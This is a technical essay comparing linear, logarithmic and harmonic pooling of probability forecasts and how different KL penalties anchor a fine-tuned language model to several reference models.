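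We can extend an example from Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar to compare the pools. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and someone draws one at random. Two forecasters each see a separate flip of that coin and estimate the probability that it has two heads. Each should answer 2/3 after seeing heads and 0 after seeing tails, which makes both forecasters calibrated.

| Flips seen | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Logarithmic pool, log-odds doubled | True frequency |
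|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and heads | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| One of each | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails and tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.139 | 0.111 | 0.100 | |

When the flips differ, the linear pool gives a probability of one third to the two-headed coin, even though one forecaster has ruled it out. The logarithmic pool correctly gives it zero, because a zero from any forecaster makes the pooled probability zero. When both flips are heads, the two pools give the same probability, which is too low because neither combines the forecasters' separate evidence for the two-headed coin.

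Random error can also make averaged probabilities too cautious. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron and colleagues, 2014) explains that the probability scale is compressed at both ends, so errors tend to pull the average towards 0.5. Suppose the right answer is 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, and two forecasters misjudge the odds by a factor of ten in opposite directions, answering 99.9% and 90.8%. Averaging their probabilities gives about 95.4%, but averaging their log-odds gives exactly 99%. Baron and colleagues say that averaging log-odds arguably avoids this bias, which may explain part of its advantage in the tournament data.

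### Exponents that sum to more than one

Multiplying the average log-odds by a factor a is the same as using a logarithmic pool whose exponents sum to a. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) sets a = 2, following a recommendation from the Good Judgment research. In the coin example, doubling the average log-odds of two forecasts of 2/3 gives 4/5, the correct probability.

Doubling works there because the two flips are separate evidence and the starting probability was 50%. If both forecasters had watched the same flip, the right answer after heads would still have been 2/3, and doubling would have worsened the expected Brier score from 0.167 to 0.180. As Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar point out, the forecasts are the same in both cases, so nobody can choose the right exponent from the forecasts alone.

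They model the forecasters' evidence as overlapping parts of a common pool of information. Averaging is best when the overlap is complete, and as it shrinks, the best formula produces more extreme forecasts. Whenever the forecasters' information differs, making the average slightly more extreme is more likely to help than to harm. They also report that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremising, which they attribute to the members being well informed and working together.

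The factors fitted to the 2014 data are consistent with this account. If n forecasters each have separate evidence, the right factor is n, which gives the multiplicative pool of Dietrich and List. The data cover more than 1,300 people and 69 events, so each event had at least about 19 forecasters on average. The best factor was below four, so their evidence probably overlapped a good deal.

Extremising also requires a baseline probability to push forecasts away from. Multiplying log-odds uses 50%, while the multiplicative pool uses the prior that the forecasters share. About 36% of the Metaculus questions resolved as yes. On those questions, the same method has a Brier score of 0.106 with a baseline of 36% and 0.111 with a baseline of 50%. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because nobody knew the exact share until the questions had resolved.

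Forecasts from AI systems may need less adjustment. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) averages several forecasts of the same event by an AI agent and finds that averaging log-odds does not consistently beat averaging probabilities. Repeated runs of one system probably share most of their knowledge, so their agreement gives little reason to move the combined forecast further from 50%. Averaging log-odds did have the practical advantage of being less affected by failed runs. If one run in five fails and is recorded as 50%, a forecast of 95% falls by about nine percentage points in the linear pool but only about four in the logarithmic pool.

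### Matching the pool to the scoring rule

The tournaments mostly used the Brier score, a version of the *quadratic* score. The other common choice is the *logarithmic* score, which penalizes a forecaster by −log p, where p is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Both are *proper*, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

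Neyman and Roughgarden show that each proper score has a matching pool. Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes and reports the distribution p, and let g be its gradient, the list of rates at which G changes with each probability. The matching pool p* satisfies

g(p*) = Σ w_i · g(p_i).

For the quadratic score, G is Σ p(y)² and g is 2p(y), so averaging g means averaging probabilities, which gives the linear pool. For the logarithmic score, G is Σ p(y)·log p(y) and g is log p(y) + 1, so averaging g means averaging log-probabilities, which gives the logarithmic pool after rescaling.

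The matching pool also has a guarantee. Suppose you trust two experts equally, and one forecasts a 90% chance of rain and the other 50%. The linear pool gives 70% and the logarithmic pool gives 75%. The table shows how much smaller the pool's loss is than the experts' average loss.

| Score and pool | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, linear pool | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Quadratic, logarithmic pool | 0.07 | −0.03 |
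| Logarithmic, linear pool | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Logarithmic, logarithmic pool | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The pool that matches a scoring rule gains the same amount whatever the outcome, and Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no other forecast has a better worst case. This guarantee doesn't cover average performance. In the superforecaster and Metaculus data, the logarithmic pool had the better Brier score, even though the Brier score matches the linear pool.

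Neyman and Roughgarden regard the choice of score as a value judgement about which differences between probabilities matter. The difference between 0.01 and 0.001 barely affects the quadratic (Brier) score but can change the logarithmic score considerably. On 847 Metaculus questions, multiplying the average log-odds by 2.5 improved the Brier score slightly, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the average logarithmic loss from 0.370 to 0.386, because the logarithmic score penalizes a few confident mistakes far more heavily.

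### Learning the weights

Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that, under the matching score, the pool's score is a concave function of the weights, so a learning procedure cannot get stuck at weights that are only locally optimal. One can start with equal weights and, after each outcome, adjust them slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. The usual measure of success is *regret*, the total loss minus the loss of the best fixed weights chosen in hindsight. For a bounded score, regret over T forecasts grows no faster than √T, so the average regret per forecast shrinks towards zero.

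The logarithmic score is unbounded, so the guarantee fails for the logarithmic pool. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives a counterexample. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two experts, and expert 1 starts with at least half the weight. In the first round, an outcome occurs to which expert 1 gave probability e^−100 and expert 2 gave one half. The logarithmic pool loses about 50 or more, while expert 2 loses only 0.69. If expert 2 forecasts perfectly from then on, the pool can never make up the difference. Starting with more weight on expert 2 doesn't help, because expert 2 could have been the one to make the error.

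An equal linear pool would have given the outcome a probability of at least 0.25, so its log loss would have been at most 1.39. Researchers had already shown how to learn weights for linear pools under the logarithmic score without assuming anything about the experts' reliability.

Neyman and Roughgarden address the logarithmic pool's large losses by assuming that every expert is calibrated. An event that an expert gives a one-in-a-million chance then happens one time in a million, so even a loss of 14 adds almost nothing to the average. Under this assumption, their algorithm keeps expected regret to roughly √T·log T. The experts need not be perfectly calibrated, as long as none of them understates a probability by more than some fixed factor. The algorithm must also choose its weights before seeing the forecasts, because it could otherwise pick weights that imitate another pool, for instance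 by turning forecasts of 90% and 50% into the linear pool's 70%.

### From forecasters to reference models

Some of this applies directly to language models, because they are pretrained to forecast text under a logarithmic score. Neyman and Roughgarden cite evidence that neural networks trained this way are often calibrated, and suggest that their method could combine such models. If a developer wants to predict the next word of a document, the forecast can be scored against the actual word, and the case for the logarithmic pool is much the same as in a forecasting tournament.

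Reference models often share training text, and this overlap in evidence is a reason to keep their exponents from summing to much more than one. Larger exponents also strengthen the veto. In the A/B/C example, raising each reference's exponent from one half to one lowers B's probability from about one in a thousand to about one in a million.

The accuracy results are harder to apply to an anchor because a forecast is scored against the one outcome that happens, while a prompt can have several good responses. The underconfidence that Ranjan and Gneiting identify as a fault in a forecast could therefore be useful variety in a policy. Calibration also means something different here, because a calibrated model gives a very low probability to responses that are rare in its training text, even if they are excellent.

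A reference model's errors are also harder to notice than a forecaster's. When an expert dismisses an event and it happens anyway, everyone sees the mistake, and the expert can be given less weight. During fine-tuning, the policy usually writes the responses that the reward model scores. If one reference wrongly gives a good response a tiny probability, a policy anchored to the logarithmic pool will seldom write it, so training may never reveal the error. A policy anchored to the linear pool can still write the response often enough for it to be scored, provided another reference often gives it.

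The tournament records provide little evidence about the range of probabilities where the two pools differ most. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar limited every forecast to between 0.001 and 0.999, but a language model gives almost any particular paragraph a probability far below 0.001.

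## Which training penalty produces which pool

Developers usually write a penalty into the training objective, and the form of that penalty determines the pool. With several references, the obvious choice is to add up penalties for the policy's distance from each one. Reverse KL penalties anchor the policy to the logarithmic pool, and forward KL penalties anchor it to the linear pool. A developer can also mix the references first and apply one reverse KL penalty to the mixture. This gives the same anchor as the forward penalties, but the policy responds to reward differently.

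| Penalty | Anchor | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Σ w_i · KL(π‖π_i) | Logarithmic pool | Pool × exp(r/β), rescaled |
| An upper bound on the line above | Harmonic pool | Pool × exp(r/β), rescaled |
| KL(π‖Σ w_i π_i) | Linear pool | Pool × exp(r/β), rescaled |
| Σ w_i · KL(π_i‖π) | Linear pool | Pool × β/(λ − r) |

In the last row, λ is a number that makes the probabilities sum to one.

### Adding reverse penalties

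With a reverse penalty for each reference, the objective is

E_π[ r(y) ] − β · Σ w_i · KL(π‖π_i).

Every KL term is an average under the policy, so their weighted sum is also an average under the policy, of

Σ w_i · log( π(y)/π_i(y) ) = log π(y) − Σ w_i · log π_i(y) = log( π(y) / Π π_i(y)^{w_i} ).

The first step works because the weights sum to one. The last denominator is the geometric mean of the references before rescaling. Let F be its sum over all responses, so that dividing by F gives the logarithmic pool, π_log. Then

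Σ w_i · KL(π‖π_i) = KL(π‖π_log) − log F.

Aminian and colleagues prove this identity and use it to solve the problem exactly. F doesn't depend on the policy, so the problem reduces to the single-reference problem with π_log as the reference. The best policy is therefore π_log · exp(r/β), rescaled.

The leftover term, −log F, is the penalty that remains when the policy equals the pool. It is zero if the references agree and grows without limit as they diverge. In the A/B/C example, F is about 0.601, so no policy can bring the weighted penalty below 0.51. The term does not change the best policy at a fixed β. But if a developer raises β whenever the weighted penalty exceeds a target, and that target is below 0.51, β will keep rising because no policy can meet the target.

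Penalty strengths also add, so a penalty of strength 0.1 for each of two references is the same as a penalty of strength 0.2 for their equal logarithmic pool. A developer who adds a second reference at the same strength without lowering the first penalty therefore doubles the overall strength and changes the anchor.

The highest value the objective can reach is

β · log Σ_y Π π_i(y)^{w_i} · exp( r(y)/β ).

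Aminian and colleagues suggest choosing the weights for each prompt by maximising this value, but doing so would never favour a mixture over the single reference that gives the highest value on its own. The value is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is convex in the weights, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed range, where one reference has all the weight. The weights have to be chosen on some other basis, such as how far the developer trusts each model.

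### The current policy as a second reference

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, apply the same identity to a single training run. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, limits how far each update can move the policy, and RLHF adds the usual KL penalty towards the initial model π_0. He and colleagues replace this arrangement with two KL penalties, one towards π_0 with weight α and one towards the current policy π_t with weight 1 − α. They call these forward penalties, but both average over the new policy, so by the usual convention they are reverse. The best next policy is

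π_0^α · π_t^{1−α} · exp(A/β), rescaled,

where A, the *advantage*, is the reward minus its expected value under the current policy. Subtracting that value makes no difference after rescaling.

On a test of helpfulness, two penalties raised the average reward from 9.07 to 9.52, and a language model judge preferred the new policy to the PPO policy 58.5% of the time. He and colleagues explain that the moving reference lets the policy reach high-reward responses that π_0 gives too little support.

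The algebra suggests a different explanation. Suppose the reward is fixed and training repeats the update until the policy stops changing. Setting π_{t+1} = π_t = π in the formula gives

π = π_0 · exp( r/(αβ) ), rescaled.

This is the policy that a single penalty of strength αβ towards π_0 would produce. With exact updates, the second reference affects how quickly the policy changes but not the final policy, and a response with zero probability under π_0 keeps zero probability. He and colleagues also find higher reward at the same distance from π_0. Exact training with a single reference already gives the highest possible reward at each distance, so the gain must come from training that gets closer to that maximum.

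### Adding forward penalties

With forward penalties, the objective is

E_π[ r(y) ] − β · Σ w_i · KL(π_i‖π).

Each KL term is now an average under a reference. The policy appears only through log π(y), and averaging log π(y) under each reference and then combining the results by weight is the same as averaging it once under the linear pool, m(y) = Σ w_i·π_i(y). This gives

Σ w_i · KL(π_i‖π) = KL(m‖π) + Σ w_i · KL(π_i‖m).

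The last term doesn't depend on the policy. It is about 0.28 in the A/B/C example and at most log 2, or 0.69, for two equally weighted references, whereas the corresponding term for reverse penalties has no upper limit. In *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, Di, Li and colleagues (2026) derive both pools for a student model with several teachers and no reward, and treat a reference model as one more teacher.

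To find the best policy, consider raising π(y) slightly. This changes the expected reward at a rate of r(y) and reduces the penalty at a rate of β·m(y)/π(y). If the total were higher for one response than for another, moving probability towards the first would improve the objective. At the optimum, the total must therefore equal the same number, λ, for every response that the policy gives:

r(y) + β · m(y)/π(y) = λ, so π(y) = β · m(y) / ( λ − r(y) ).

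Aminian and colleagues give this solution, with λ set so that the probabilities sum to one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how reward training narrows a model to a single way of solving problems, derives the same formula for one reference. If the pool gives every response some probability, λ must exceed the highest reward, or the formula would give a negative or infinite probability. Aminian and colleagues show that λ exceeds the highest reward by at most β.

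That limit also sets a minimum probability for responses with low rewards. If a response's reward is Δ below the highest, its probability is at least m(y)/(1 + Δ/β). At Δ = 10β, that minimum is one eleventh of the response's probability under the pool.

### A reverse penalty towards the linear pool

In the remaining design, the developer mixes the references into a single distribution m and penalises KL(π‖m). This is again a single-reference problem, so the best policy is m · exp(r/β), rescaled. Like the sum of reverse penalties, this design needs each reference's probability for the response. It differs only in taking the logarithm of the average probability instead of averaging the logarithms.

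The table compares the two policies anchored to the linear pool in the A/B/C example, when only B earns a reward.

| r/β for B | B, reverse penalty | B, forward penalties | C, reverse penalty | C, forward penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.92 | 0.00005 | 0.02 |

With no reward, both policies equal the pool, and at modest rewards they remain close. At r/β = 10, the reverse penalty has almost eliminated C, while the forward penalties leave it at 2%. The odds of B against the other responses grow exponentially with its reward under the reverse penalty, but roughly in proportion to it under forward penalties. B reaches 99% probability at a reward of about 6β under the reverse penalty and about 80β under forward penalties.

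A forward penalty therefore slows the policy's concentration on one response but can't stop it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proves that a large enough finite reward advantage can give the best strategy any share of the probability below one, and counts this as a failure of the forward penalty.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) examines whether the optimal policies under the two kinds of penalty are interchangeable. The formulas show that they are not when the reward and β are the same. If every response has some probability under the linear pool, a developer could turn one into the other by replacing r with −β·log(λ − r). But λ would be hard to calculate because it depends on the prompt and on every response's reward.

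### Responses that no reference gives

Aminian and colleagues describe the forward-penalised policy as covering the union of the references' supports. The policy does keep some probability on every output that any reference can produce. The objective doesn't confine it to those outputs, although their formula seems to, since π(y) is zero wherever m(y) is zero.

Suppose the A/B/C example has a fourth response, D, with zero probability under both references. A, B and C earn no reward, and D earns R. Without D, the best policy is the linear pool and λ equals β. Giving D a little probability raises the expected reward at a rate of R. Taking that probability from the other responses lowers the objective at a rate of β, because the policy then gives the references' usual responses less often. The forward penalty has no additional term for D, since it averages only over responses that the references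 give.

If R is below β, the policy gives D zero probability. If R is above β, λ rises to R, the probability of every other response is multiplied by β/R, and D gets the remaining 1 − β/R. The policy then gives D half the time at R = 2β and 90% of the time at R = 10β, although no reference ever gives it. The formula of Aminian and colleagues misses this case because it assumes that r + β·m/π = λ for every response. When m(y) is zero, the reward only has to be at most λ, and a response whose reward equals λ can have positive probability.

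Very small probabilities give almost the same result as zero. If the linear pool gives D a probability of 10^-12 and R is 2β, the formula applies exactly, and D still gets about half the probability. Under a reverse penalty to the same pool, D's probability would be about 7 × 10^-12, and it would need a reward of nearly 28β to reach one half.

Moving a share d of the probability to such a response adds a penalty of −β·log(1 − d), whatever the response contains. For half the probability, the penalty is 0.69β, whether D is an original proof or a string of repeated rare tokens that the reward model happens to score highly. A forward penalty therefore gives little protection against responses of the second kind, and preventing them is one of the main reasons for having an anchor. The policy would still have to produce D during training, which it will seldom do at first if it starts from one of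 the references.

The same freedom can be useful when the reward is reliable. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) trains a model with a reward based on checking its answers, and penalises it for moving away from a rough reference derived from its own current policy. Forward KL works significantly better than reverse KL as this penalty. According to the paper, this is because forward KL penalises the policy only for discarding plausible tokens and leaves it free to explore others, while reverse KL forces it to imitate an imperfect reference.

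### How Jensen's inequality led to the harmonic pool

*Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, by Le, Tran and colleagues, starts from the sum of reverse penalties to extend direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without first building a reward model. DPO inverts the formula for the best policy. If π is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), then the policy's probabilities imply a reward of β·log(π/π_ref), apart from a constant that cancels when comparing two responses. Training adjusts the policy until these implied rewards match people's preferences.

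To use DPO with several references, Le and colleagues needed a formula for the best policy. They thought an exact one would be hard to derive because the KL terms are nonlinear, so they replaced the objective with a simpler lower bound. The bound comes from Jensen's inequality, which implies that an average of logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average:

Σ w_i · log( π/π_i ) ≤ log( Σ w_i · π/π_i ) = log( π · Σ w_i/π_i ).

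The left side is the original penalty on a response, and the right side is its replacement. Since Σ w_i/π_i is one over the harmonic mean, the right side is log(π/harmonic mean). The policy that maximizes the lower bound is therefore the harmonic pool times exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to 1.

The approximation was unnecessary because the logarithms in the original penalty combine into log π minus the log of the geometric mean. The exact DPO loss is also simple, because the implied reward is β·Σ w_i·log(π/π_i) and the constant F cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's.

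Jensen's inequality also gives a bound in the other direction. The penalty for moving away from the linear pool is never more than the sum of reverse penalties, and that sum is never more than the penalty of Le and colleagues. The three penalties agree on a response only when all the references give it the same probability. For B in the A/B/C example, the three means before rescaling are:

- arithmetic: 0.2
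- geometric: 0.00063
- harmonic: 0.000002

The approximation therefore makes B about 316 times less likely relative to A than the original objective would, so B needs about 5.8β more reward to reach the same odds.

Weights also have less influence in the harmonic pool. If reference 2's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the geometric mean for B rises from 0.00063 to 0.11, but the harmonic mean rises only to 0.00001. The harmonic mean is never more than π_i(y)/w_i for any reference i, just as the linear pool's probability is never less than w_i·π_i(y). Cutting a cautious model's weight tenfold weakens its veto by at most about a factor of ten in the harmonic pool, but can weaken it far more in the logarithmic pool.

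The difference is larger for whole responses, because two models' log-probabilities for the same long text can differ by hundreds of units. The harmonic mean is then almost exactly the lowest probability divided by that reference's weight, so the other references hardly affect it.

Le and colleagues found that such differences could make training unstable, and limited them by clipping. Their method keeps every other reference's log-probability within a chosen percentage of the starting model's. For example, if the starting model gives a response a log-probability of −200 and the limit is 10%, another reference's log-probability can be no lower than −220. This limits the veto and ties the anchor more closely to the starting model. The method also recalculates the weights for each pair of responses, giving more weight to references that distinguish sharply between the two. The same response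 can therefore have a different pooled probability depending on which response it is paired with, so the anchor is no longer a single distribution. Any gains from this method are evidence for the combination of pooling, clipping and reweighting, and only weak evidence for the harmonic pool by itself.

Aminian and colleagues also derive a DPO loss for forward penalties. The implied reward is −β·m(y)/π(y), apart from a constant. This reward can become extremely negative when the policy gives a response much less probability than the pool does, and they need a stronger condition on the ratio m(y)/π(y) to guarantee the result.

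### A family from the minimum to the maximum

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that all three pools belong to one family, the *generalised means*. A generalised mean raises the probabilities to a power τ, averages them, and reverses the power:

( Σ w_i · π_i(y)^τ )^{1/τ}, rescaled to sum to one.

The pool is linear at τ = 1, harmonic at τ = −1, and logarithmic in the limit as τ approaches zero. It approaches the minimum of the references' probabilities as τ becomes very negative, and the maximum as τ becomes very large.

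Each mean also comes from a measure of distance. The *α-divergence* between distributions q and p is

D_α(q‖p) = ( 1 − Σ q(y)^α · p(y)^{1−α} ) / ( α(1 − α) ).

The α-divergence approaches KL(q‖p) as α approaches one, and KL(p‖q) as α approaches zero. Chan and colleagues prove that the distribution with the smallest weighted sum of α-divergences to the references is the generalised mean with τ = 1 − α. The policy π affects the sum only through Σ_y π(y)^α · S(y), where S(y) = Σ w_i·π_i(y)^{1−α}. At the optimum, π(y)^{α−1}·S(y) must be the same for every response, so π(y) is proportional to S(y)^{1/(1−α)}.

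In the A/B/C example, the family gives B the following probabilities.

| Pool | τ | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −∞ | 0.0000017 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.0000033 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 0.0011 |
| Linear | 1 | 0.20 |
| Quadratic | 2 | 0.24 |
| Maximum | +∞ | 0.29 |

Chan and colleagues use the term consensus-seeking for pools with τ ≤ 0, where a response has zero probability if any reference gives it zero. They call pools with τ > 0 coverage-seeking, because a response has nonzero probability as long as at least one reference gives it some.

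The division is sharp only for probabilities of exactly zero. For 0 < τ ≤ 1, the pool gives a response at least w_i^{1/τ} times its probability under reference i. With two equally weighted references, that fraction is one half at τ = 1, a quarter at τ = 0.5 and about one in a thousand at τ = 0.1. B's actual probability is 0.13 at τ = 0.5 and 0.007 at τ = 0.1. A developer who finds the linear pool too permissive and the logarithmic pool too strict can therefore choose a τ between 0 and 1 and know how far one reference can suppress another's behaviour.

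The family also justifies the harmonic pool better than a loose bound does. Up to a constant factor, the pool's α-divergence is the *chi-squared divergence*, Σ (π − π_i)²/π_i, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. However, the theorem covers only pooling without a reward, and the policy's response to reward depends on the divergence. With a chi-squared penalty for each reference, the best policy multiplies the harmonic mean by (r − λ)/(2β) and gives zero probability to any response whose reward is below λ. The policy that Le and colleagues derive has the same anchor but responds exponentially to reward, as it would under a single reverse KL penalty towards the harmonic pool. A description of a training method therefore has to specify the divergence as well as the pool.

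### How much preference data each penalty needs

The formulas so far assume that the reward is known. In RLHF it is estimated from n human comparisons, and errors in the estimate carry over to the policy. Statistical theory describes how fast the resulting loss shrinks as n grows.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) show in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that, with a single reference and a reverse KL penalty, a number of samples proportional to 1/ε is enough to bring the error down to ε when ε is small. They note that earlier analyses needed a number proportional to 1/ε², the same as without a KL penalty. Aminian and colleagues extend the faster rate to several references and also analyse forward penalties.

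They measure the *regularised gap*, which is how much reward minus penalty the policy loses because it was trained on an estimated reward rather than the true one. Their upper bound on this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a sum of reverse penalties and 1/√n for forward penalties, where n is the number of comparisons. Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes ten times as many comparisons with reverse penalties and a hundred times as many with forward ones.

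The faster rate arises because the regularised objective is nearly flat around its maximum, so a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to the square of the error. That square shrinks like 1/n. The proof for forward penalties uses a less precise step that leaves the error unsquared. Both results are upper bounds, so they don't show that forward penalties need more data.

The constants also matter at realistic sample sizes. Suppose rewards are at most 1, and let L be the logarithm of the number of candidate reward functions divided by the allowed probability of failure. The bounds are

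reverse: about 6,990 · C_log · L/(β·n)

forward: about 118 · C_lin · √(L/n).

C_log and C_lin are *coverage constants*, which limit how many times more often the trained policy can give a response than the pool does. Even with both at their minimum of 1 and β = 0.1, the reverse bound becomes smaller only when n exceeds about 350,000 × L, or 3.5 million comparisons for L = 10.

In practice the coverage constants differ, and disagreement between the references raises C_log much more than C_lin. In the A/B/C example, suppose training might lead the policy to give B every time. The linear pool gives B one time in five, so C_lin is 5. The logarithmic pool gives B about one time in 950, so C_log is about 950. If each reference gave the other's special response a probability of 10^-12 instead of 10^-6, C_log would rise to about 950,000, while C_lin would stay at 5. If one reference gave B zero probability,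 the logarithmic pool would too, and C_log would be infinite for any policy that used B.

Aminian and colleagues bound C_log by the weighted geometric mean of the references' own coverage constants. This bound requires each reference to cover the policy on its own, which is least likely when the references have different skills. The bound can also be far too high. In the example, each reference almost never gives one of the responses, so each has a coverage constant of a million. Their geometric mean is therefore also a million, while the pool's true constant is 950.

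In the algorithms that Aminian and colleagues analyse, people compare pairs of responses drawn from the pool, so a response with low coverage rarely appears in the data. In 10,000 comparisons, B would appear about 4,000 times if the responses came from the linear pool and about 21 times if they came from the logarithmic pool. With only 21 examples, the reward model would learn little about whether B is good.

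The two regularised gaps also have different targets, since each measures how far the trained policy is from the best policy under its own penalty. If B is a valuable skill to which reference 2 gives almost no probability, a policy can come very close to the best one under reverse penalties and still almost never use B.

Aminian and colleagues also bound the loss in reward, ignoring the penalty, and find a rate of 1/√n for both directions. For forward penalties, they get this rate by setting β to 1/n. With 10,000 comparisons, β would be 0.0001, so a reward advantage of 0.01 would give one response at least 99% of the probability.

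## Which behaviours each pool lets a fine-tuned policy reach

A reverse KL penalty penalizes some changes to a policy more than others. With several references, the choice of pool determines how their penalties combine. Under the linear pool, the penalty on a new policy stays close to its distance from the nearest reference. The logarithmic pool averages the distances, and under the harmonic pool the penalty depends mostly on the furthest reference.

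### The cost of copying one reference

The linear pool m gives every response a probability of at least w_i·π_i(y), so log(π/m) is at most log(π/π_i) + log(1/w_i). Averaging both sides over the policy's responses gives

KL(π‖m) ≤ KL(π‖π_i) + log(1/w_i).

A policy that copies reference i exactly has KL(π‖π_i) = 0, so its KL divergence from the linear pool is at most log(1/w_i), however low the other references' probabilities are. This bound is 0.69 for a weight of one half and 2.3 for a weight of one tenth.

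This also limits how much reward the policy can lose because of the anchor. The policy can always copy reference i, so the best policy earns at least that reference's average reward minus β·log(1/w_i). With ten equally weighted references and β = 0.1, the best policy scores no more than 0.23 below the highest-scoring reference.

A policy can also change the mixture without moving far from the pool. If it mixes the references with shares v_i instead of w_i, its divergence from the pool is at most Σ v_i·log(v_i/w_i), the divergence between the two sets of shares. With two references, a policy that gives reference 1 a share of 0.9 has a divergence of at most 0.37 from an equal mixture.

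The logarithmic pool has no such limit. Rearranging the identity for a sum of reverse penalties gives

KL(π‖π_log) = Σ w_i · KL(π‖π_i) − log(1/F),

where F is again the sum of the geometric means before rescaling. Heskes (1997), in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, proved this for forecasts, with the true distribution in place of the policy. Heskes calls the last term the *ambiguity*. It equals the weighted average divergence from the pool to the experts.

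In forecasting, the ambiguity is a benefit because it measures how much closer the pool is to the truth than the experts are on average. In fine-tuning, it lowers every policy's penalty by the same amount, so their penalties differ only through the weighted average of each policy's divergences from the references. That average can become arbitrarily large if even one reference gives very low probability to behaviour the policy produces.

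For the harmonic pool the inequality runs the other way. The harmonic mean is never more than π_i(y)/w_i, so

KL(π‖π_harm) ≥ KL(π‖π_i) − log(1/w_i) − log(1/H),

where H is the sum of the harmonic means before rescaling. Since this holds for every reference, it holds for the one furthest from the policy.

The table gives the costs in the A/B/C example with equal weights. Multiplying a cost by β converts it into units of reward.

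| Policy | Linear | Logarithmic | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies reference 1 | 0.28 | 2.07 | 4.37 |
| Copies reference 1, if reference 2 gives B 10^-12 | 0.28 | 4.83 | 9.90 |
| Always gives A | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.000007 |

The last row shows that the linear pool penalises some behaviour more than the logarithmic pool does. Each pool's probabilities sum to one, so a pool that penalises B and C less by giving them more probability must penalise A more. For a developer who wants the policy to settle on what the references share, the logarithmic pool imposes the smaller penalty.

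### How much reward a behaviour needs

A divergence measures the cost of a whole policy. For a single behaviour, it is more useful to ask how much extra reward would make it as common as the usual response. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives the answer for a reverse penalty. B becomes as likely as A when

r(B) − r(A) = β · log( π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ).

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula on a toy problem with a hundred possible outputs. One good output had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of about −4.05 under the reference. Another had a reward of 1 but a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the policy should switch from the first to the second as β falls below 0.25/1.9, or about 0.132. In their simulation, the switch came between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

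In the A/B/C example, B needs a reward advantage of 1.1β under the linear pool, 6.9β under the logarithmic pool and 12.6β under the harmonic pool. The logarithmic figure is the average of what B would need with reference 1 alone as the anchor (0.4β) and with reference 2 alone (13.3β), because the pool weights the two references equally.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) rewrites the penalty term −KL(π‖π_ref) as the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its responses are, plus the policy's average of log π_ref(y). Anchoring with weight β therefore rewards variety and adds β·log π_ref(y) to the reward for each response. Under the logarithmic pool, this added reward is, up to a constant, the weighted average of the rewards the references would add separately.

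The next table varies reference 2's weight and its probability for B. Each entry is the value of r/β at which B becomes as likely as A.

| Weight of reference 2 | Its probability for B | Linear | Logarithmic | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10^-3 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 10^-6 | 1.1 | 6.9 | 12.6 |
| 0.5 | 10^-12 | 1.1 | 13.8 | 26.4 |
| 0.1 | 10^-6 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 11.0 |
| 0.1 | 10^-12 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 24.8 |
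| 0.9 | 10^-6 | 2.7 | 12.0 | 13.2 |

Each time reference 2's probability for B falls by a factor of ten, the penalty on B rises by 2.3 under the harmonic pool and by 2.3 times reference 2's weight under the logarithmic pool. It hardly changes under the linear pool. Adjusting the weights therefore has the most effect under the logarithmic pool, where reducing reference 2's weight from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the penalty from 12.0 to 1.7.

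Whether B overtakes A under each pool depends on β. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and only B is correct, so B has an advantage of 1. At β = 0.1, B needs an advantage of 0.11 under the linear pool, 0.69 under the logarithmic and 1.26 under the harmonic, so it overtakes A under the first two but not the third. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the largest required advantage is only about 0.013, so B overtakes A under all three pools.

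If A and B earn the same reward, fine-tuning keeps their ratio the same as in the anchor at any β. That ratio is one B for every three As under the linear pool, one for every 950 under the logarithmic pool and one for every 300,000 under the harmonic pool. Equal rewards are common in training on mathematics and code, where every correct answer earns the same score, so fine-tuning can't undo a veto on a second correct method.

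### Soft and hard vetoes

A language model turns its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities with a *softmax*, which exponentiates each score and then rescales. An exponential is never zero, so every response keeps some probability. The veto in a logarithmic pool of such models is therefore soft, meaning it increases the penalty for a behaviour but doesn't rule it out.

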